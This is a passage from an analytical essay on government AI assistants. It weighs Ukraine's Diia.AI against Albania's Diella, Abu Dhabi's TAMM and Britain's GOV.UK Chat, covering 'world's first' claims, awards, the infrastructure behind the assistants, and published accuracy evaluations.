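It is less clear how much of the work Diella did in the conversation. A2 CNN's *"Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant with voice and image* explains that users log in, say what they need without knowing the name of the service, and get an answer based on information from the relevant institution. An earlier Albanian Government announcement promised that the assistant would complete the whole application for certain documents. NDTV's *Meet Diella, World's 1st AI-Made Minister Tasked To Curb Albania Corruption*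 says that it issues documents with electronic stamps. These accounts suggest that people could order documents through Diella months before Diia.AI existed, though it is possible that Diella only sealed some documents that people had ordered through the ordinary forms.

| Assistant | Date opened | Area covered | What it could complete at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMM assistant, Abu Dhabi | October 2024 | One emirate | Vehicle licence renewal, according to the Media Office |
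| Diella, Albania | 19 January 2025 | National | Probably orders for official documents |
| Diia.AI on the portal | 1 September 2025 | National | Income certificate |
| GOV.UK Chat in the app | 26 March 2026 | National | Nothing; answers only |
| Diia.AI in the app | 14 May 2026 | National | Two residence extracts and payment of traffic fines |

Ukraine was not the first to put a government assistant in a mobile app, since TAMM and GOV.UK Chat both did so earlier. If Abu Dhabi's announcement is accurate, Ukraine was probably not the first to deliver a service in a chat either. Ukraine can still say that Abu Dhabi is an emirate and not a country, but this argument doesn't work against Albania. Zelenskyy's "one of the world's first" is the safest version of the claim.

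TAMM may also be the more useful example of delivery at scale. Apolitical reports that the Abu Dhabi government said it had completed more than 1.9 million service cases through conversational AI by January 2026. Diia.AI had delivered a little over 8,000 income certificates on the portal by July, and the ministry has not published a count for the app. Abu Dhabi's number is also self-reported, and a "case" may be smaller than a certificate. In October 2025, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced AutoGov, which manages recurring services automatically according to preferences the user sets. Ukrainian officials have so far only discussed doing the same with small fines.

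### What the awards and rankings measure

The World Record Book recognised Diia.AI in November 2025 in its "First" and "Invention" categories. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Breaks New Ground*, the record was for the first AI assistant to provide government services at the national level. But at the ceremony, the organisation's representative, Hanna Krysiuk, said that Ukraine was the first country to create "a national assistant for government services". Her wording is much broader and would be wrong even by the ministry's account, since it had already credited other countries with such assistants.

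Neither report of the ceremony says which foreign systems the organisation examined or whether it considered Diella. The record concerns which country launched an assistant first, so it isn't evidence that Diia.AI is accurate, secure or widely useful. The assistant was then an open beta on Diia's portal and was not yet in the app, which had 23 million users. Kyiv Post nonetheless reported that the record was for a working system serving 23 million people, not a pilot.

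Other publications have since repeated the "world's first" description, sometimes making it seem more authoritative than it is. For example, it appears in the OECD's policy database, but Ukraine's own contact point supplied that entry.

The Best Cases Award, which Diia.AI won in 2025 in the category for services to citizens, carries more weight because European Commission officials chose the winners. Public Sector Tech Watch's *Best Cases Award* sets out the rules for the 2026 edition. The team at this Commission observatory, which runs the competition, scores each entry from 1 to 5 on six criteria, using information the applicant provides. A committee of Commission policy officers then picks the winners from a shortlist.

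The assessment gives 25% each to impact and to the testing and implementation process, 20% to interoperability, and 10% each to innovativeness, transparency, and the potential for reuse. Pilots are eligible, and the impact can be achieved or anticipated. The rules do not require the organisers to test a product themselves.

If the 2025 rules were similar, the award shows that officials found Ukraine's description of Diia.AI more convincing than those of the other applicants in its category. Living-in.EU's *Deadline extended* gives the closing date for entries as 15 September 2025, two weeks after Diia.AI opened to the public, so the officials had very little experience of the assistant to draw on. Digital State UA's headline about "Europe's Top GovTech Solution" is misleading, because the competition covered only the administrations that applied.

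Some of the praise comes from Ukraine's partners. An EU project run by Estonia's e-Governance Academy paid for the Ukrainian delegation's trip to the award ceremony. The academy also published Plantera and Hirv's report, which presents Diia.AI as a "blueprint for leapfrogging". The academy has a stake in the success of Ukraine's digital services, though that doesn't make the report's assessment wrong.

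National rankings are even less informative about the assistant. Fedorov told Google that Ukraine aimed to be among the top three countries for AI integration and adoption in the public sector by 2030. Three months later, Tsvok described the target as the top three for AI "development and adoption", without limiting it to government. That goal is far more difficult because Ukraine would have to compete with the United States and China in developing AI.

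Neither official said which ranking would count. The Gaze's *Digital Innovation* reports that Ukraine rose 14 places to 40th in the Government AI Readiness Index for 2025. It would have to overtake 37 more countries to reach third. Progress usually gets harder near the top, where competing governments are also investing heavily.

### What Ukraine had built before the assistant

Adding Gemini was a comparatively small step for Ukraine because the state already had most of what an assistant needs. Another government would first have to check whether it has the same things.

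An assistant that orders documents must verify the user's identity. Diia does this through BankID, which has the user's bank confirm their identity, or through biometric documents. Koval told WIRED Greece that these two methods cover 97% of the adult population. GOV.UK Chat never fetches personal records, so its users need only an account with an email address and password.

The assistant also needs access to government registers. Ukraine already had Trembita to carry queries between government databases, and the tax service was issuing income certificates electronically. If an official has to look up the income figures by hand, the assistant can accept the request but cannot deliver the certificate any faster.

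Standardised services also help Gemini fill in orders, because it needs to know what inputs each service takes. Kitsoft told GovInsider in *How low-code sets the foundation for the world's first government AI agent* that it stores every Liquio service in the same way, so "it's clear what is the input of the service". In a country where each ministry commissioned its own forms from a different supplier, developers would have to work out the inputs for each service separately.

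Finally, Diia had over 24 million app users, although a smaller audience would be enough to find out whether an assistant works.

In their report for four Spanish regions and the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, Plantera and Hirv found that agencies there kept data in separate silos, so entrepreneurs had to give the same information several times. They warn that an administration "cannot leapfrog these foundations", and that putting AI on top of disconnected systems makes existing problems worse. They also praise Ukraine for leapfrogging, which is compatible with this warning if Ukraine skipped the slow repair of paper procedures but still had to build the identity system, data exchange and registers.

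Their advice therefore differs by region. For Andalusia, they recommend starting with a layer that connects the systems and lets people search municipal and regional portals together. For Extremadura, where many rural entrepreneurs have limited digital skills, they suggest a voice assistant that only gives advice and can transfer users to a human. Neither region would begin by copying Diia.AI's ability to produce documents.

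Ukraine's wartime experience is harder to reproduce. Koval writes that the urgency of war "has swept away the old bureaucracy". In the first days of the full-scale invasion, the state closed its registers to protect the data, which made the app's digital passports unavailable. Diia quickly introduced a temporary identity document with the holder's passport details and tax number. A team that has worked under this pressure may well launch an AI assistant faster than a ministry with several layers of approval.

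The same episode shows a limit of the design. If the state had to close its registers again, Diia.AI could still explain services but could not produce extracts. A government that wants to rely on an assistant in an emergency would need some equivalent of that temporary document.

Governments without these foundations could still copy parts of the approach. They could build an assistant that only explains services, which requires accurate published guidance but no access to registers. They could also adopt the rule that a language model may select a service but conventional software must carry it out. This limits the damage from a wrong answer, whichever company supplies the model.

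### Reuse of Ukrainian software abroad

No foreign government appears to have adopted Diia.AI. The clearest example of reuse involves Liquio, the platform that runs the portal's services. Kitsoft, the UN's International Telecommunication Union and the government of Mauritania held a five-day workshop in Nouakchott for more than 30 ministry representatives, according to Digital State UA's *In just 5 days*.

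Five teams worked on one service, which registers companies with the national social security fund. Kitsoft says the teams studied the existing process, decided which register data to use and wrote the specification using AI tools built into Liquio. Digital State UA says they launched the service by the end of the week but does not say how many companies have used it.

The workshop suggests that officials new to Liquio can learn to assemble a service quickly. It is weaker evidence that Mauritania could run an assistant like Diia.AI, which would need many such services, connected registers and a model that performs well in the languages people there use.

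Diia.Engine, Ukraine's other low-code platform, is also available for reuse. Interoperable Europe, the EU's catalogue of shared government software, lists it as open source and says it can cut development costs by up to half. In the Open Government Partnership's *Institutionalize the Diia.Engine Platform*, Ukraine commits to helping other institutions and countries replicate it. The commitment acknowledges that connecting the platform often requires updating older registers, which could offset much of the saving.

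This openness may not help a government that wants the assistant itself, because Diia.AI on the portal most likely runs on Liquio, not Diia.Engine. Such a government could use Diia.Engine to build the registers and services that an assistant needs, then write its own connection to a language model.

### Objections and the ministry's replies

One of the main objections to the "ready-made blueprint" claim comes from the ministry's own AI centre. According to the European Commission profile cited by Apolitical, the centre said the system needed more documentation and governance work before others could reuse it or Ukraine could bring it fully into line with EU rules. Koval's opinion piece doesn't mention this. Other governments can learn from Ukraine's choices, but they don't yet have complete instructions for repeating them.

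Critics can also point out how few services people can complete in the chat. Kyiv Post wrote in November 2025 that the system handled over 200, including marriage certificates, but the assistant could explain about 200 services and deliver only one. The ministry says it is expanding the list gradually and using feedback to improve the assistant before adding more. This is sensible for services that could affect people's money or legal status, but it means Diia.AI has so far shown that the method works only for simple extracts and payments, not for disputed compensation claims or applications that an official has to assess.

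Koval responds to concerns about weak data protection supervision by pointing to the ministry's gradual approach to regulation. She cites a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI products under expert supervision and receive audits for bias and privacy, and a self-regulatory organisation whose members include Grammarly and MacPaw. These measures may improve private products, but they do little for someone who believes the ministry itself has mishandled their data, because a voluntary association of companies has no authority over a ministry.

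Fedorov told Google that the sandbox was also open to public-sector products. The ministry would have a stronger reply if it tested Diia.AI there and published the results, but it does not appear to have done so.

The lack of an independent evaluation is a more fundamental problem because it makes the other replies hard to judge. The ministry can point to its red team, users' ratings and an early satisfaction score, but it has not published an accuracy rate for the assistant's advice.

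### What Britain published about GOV.UK Chat

The British government tested its assistant on far fewer people before opening it to everyone. Its first pilot, on the web, had 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. Another 641 people then tried a version in the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results and methods.

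| Measure | Published result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | 90%, up from 76% in the earliest test |
| Questions within its scope that it answered | 88% |
| App users who found it useful | 73% |
| App users who were satisfied | 64% |
| Average time to answer | 10.7 seconds |
| Attempts to make it produce harmful or inappropriate replies | 508, none successful |

Subject specialists and automated tools assessed the answers. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK, so a reply that covered only part of a question could fail. The 90% accuracy figure is therefore more impressive than it would be under a looser definition. But if the 15,000 questions asked in the weeks after the soft launch were all within its scope, roughly 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete.

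Because the methods are published, readers can also see which numbers are weaker. The 73% who found the assistant useful probably come from the app study's survey, which had only 45 responses. Even if those respondents were typical of all users, the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The team also reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from the same study, which is a much better basis for judging quality. Apolitical reports a higher satisfaction score for Diia.AI than the British one, above 80%, but gives no sample size, so readers can't check its margin of error in the same way.

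During the pilots, the team noticed that GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer to an ambiguous question, so it let the assistant ask for clarification. People were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies, but it decided to put accuracy before speed. Like Ukraine, Britain uses a commercial model. It chose Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, after also testing open-source models.

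Testing continued after the launch. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. Such monitoring matters for any assistant whose model or guidance changes, because an accuracy rate from a pilot goes out of date.

Britain's caution meant that its assistant reached fewer people. Only about 7,800 people used GOV.UK Chat in the weeks between its soft launch and official launch, while 100,000 tried Diia.AI on its first day in the app. Ukraine also reached people sooner and gave them services that Britain's assistant doesn't offer. Ukraine could have published an evaluation without giving up these advantages, because the ministry could have measured the accuracy of the portal's advice during the eight months before the app launch.

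An official accuracy rate still needs outside checks. In May 2026, specialists from Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked GOV.UK Chat common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) reports that the chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return. But it answered that a person who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, when such a gift can be taxable.

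In another test, the specialists told the assistant they had a £33,000 pension and asked whether they had to repay a heating payment. The assistant began with a confident "no", although the answer depends on total income. It then suggested checking the income threshold, but someone who read only the first sentence could have been misled. The group concluded that accuracy on tax questions seemed lower than the official 90%, but noted that its sample was small.

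Ukrainian specialists could test Diia.AI in the same way without waiting for the ministry or a new regulator. A few housing lawyers with Diia accounts could ask it 100 common questions about compensation for damaged homes, compare the answers with the current rules and publish every mistake they found.
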